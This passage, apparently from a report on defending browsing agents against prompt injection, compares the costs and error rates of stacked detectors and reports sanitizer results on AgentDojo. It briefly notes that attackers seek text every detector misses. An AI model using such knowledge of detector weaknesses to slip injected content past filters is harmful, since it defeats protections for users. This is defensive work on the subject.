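An operator can save money by using an expensive detector only to check a cheap one's alarms. At its default setting, BrowseSafe-Guard costs $0.18 per 1,000 pages and flags about 74 harmless ones. Sending only those to a leading general model, which costs $19 to $181 per 1,000 pages, would bring the total to about $1.60 to $14. The expensive model could correct many of the false alarms, but it would not check the attacks that BrowseSafe-Guard missed.

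A second detector can reduce missed attacks or false alarms, depending on how the operator combines it with the first. Suppose each detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. The ranges below depend on how much their errors overlap.

| Rule for blocking a page | Attacks caught | Harmless pages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector flags it | 90–100% | 1–2% |
| Both detectors flag it | 80–90% | 0–1% |

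Attackers can look for text that both detectors miss, which pushes the first rule towards 90%. People who write harmless pages don't try to avoid either detector, so the combined false alarm rate can be almost the sum of the detectors' separate rates. If three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of pages independently, an assistant that reads ten pages for an answer would lose at least one harmless page about 26% of the time.

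Cleaning can also remove text that users need. The loss was small in Guo and Wei's system but larger for the agents that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 83.0% of its AgentDojo tasks without the sanitizer and 74.1% with it. The researchers examined nine tasks that failed more often with the sanitizer, and attributed two to the sanitizer deleting necessary information and seven to mistakes by the agent.

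Adding their other filter, which removes private data from the agent's requests, reduced the share of completed tasks further, to 58.4%. The sanitizer had already reduced the attack success rate to zero, so the added filter stopped no additional attacks on this benchmark.
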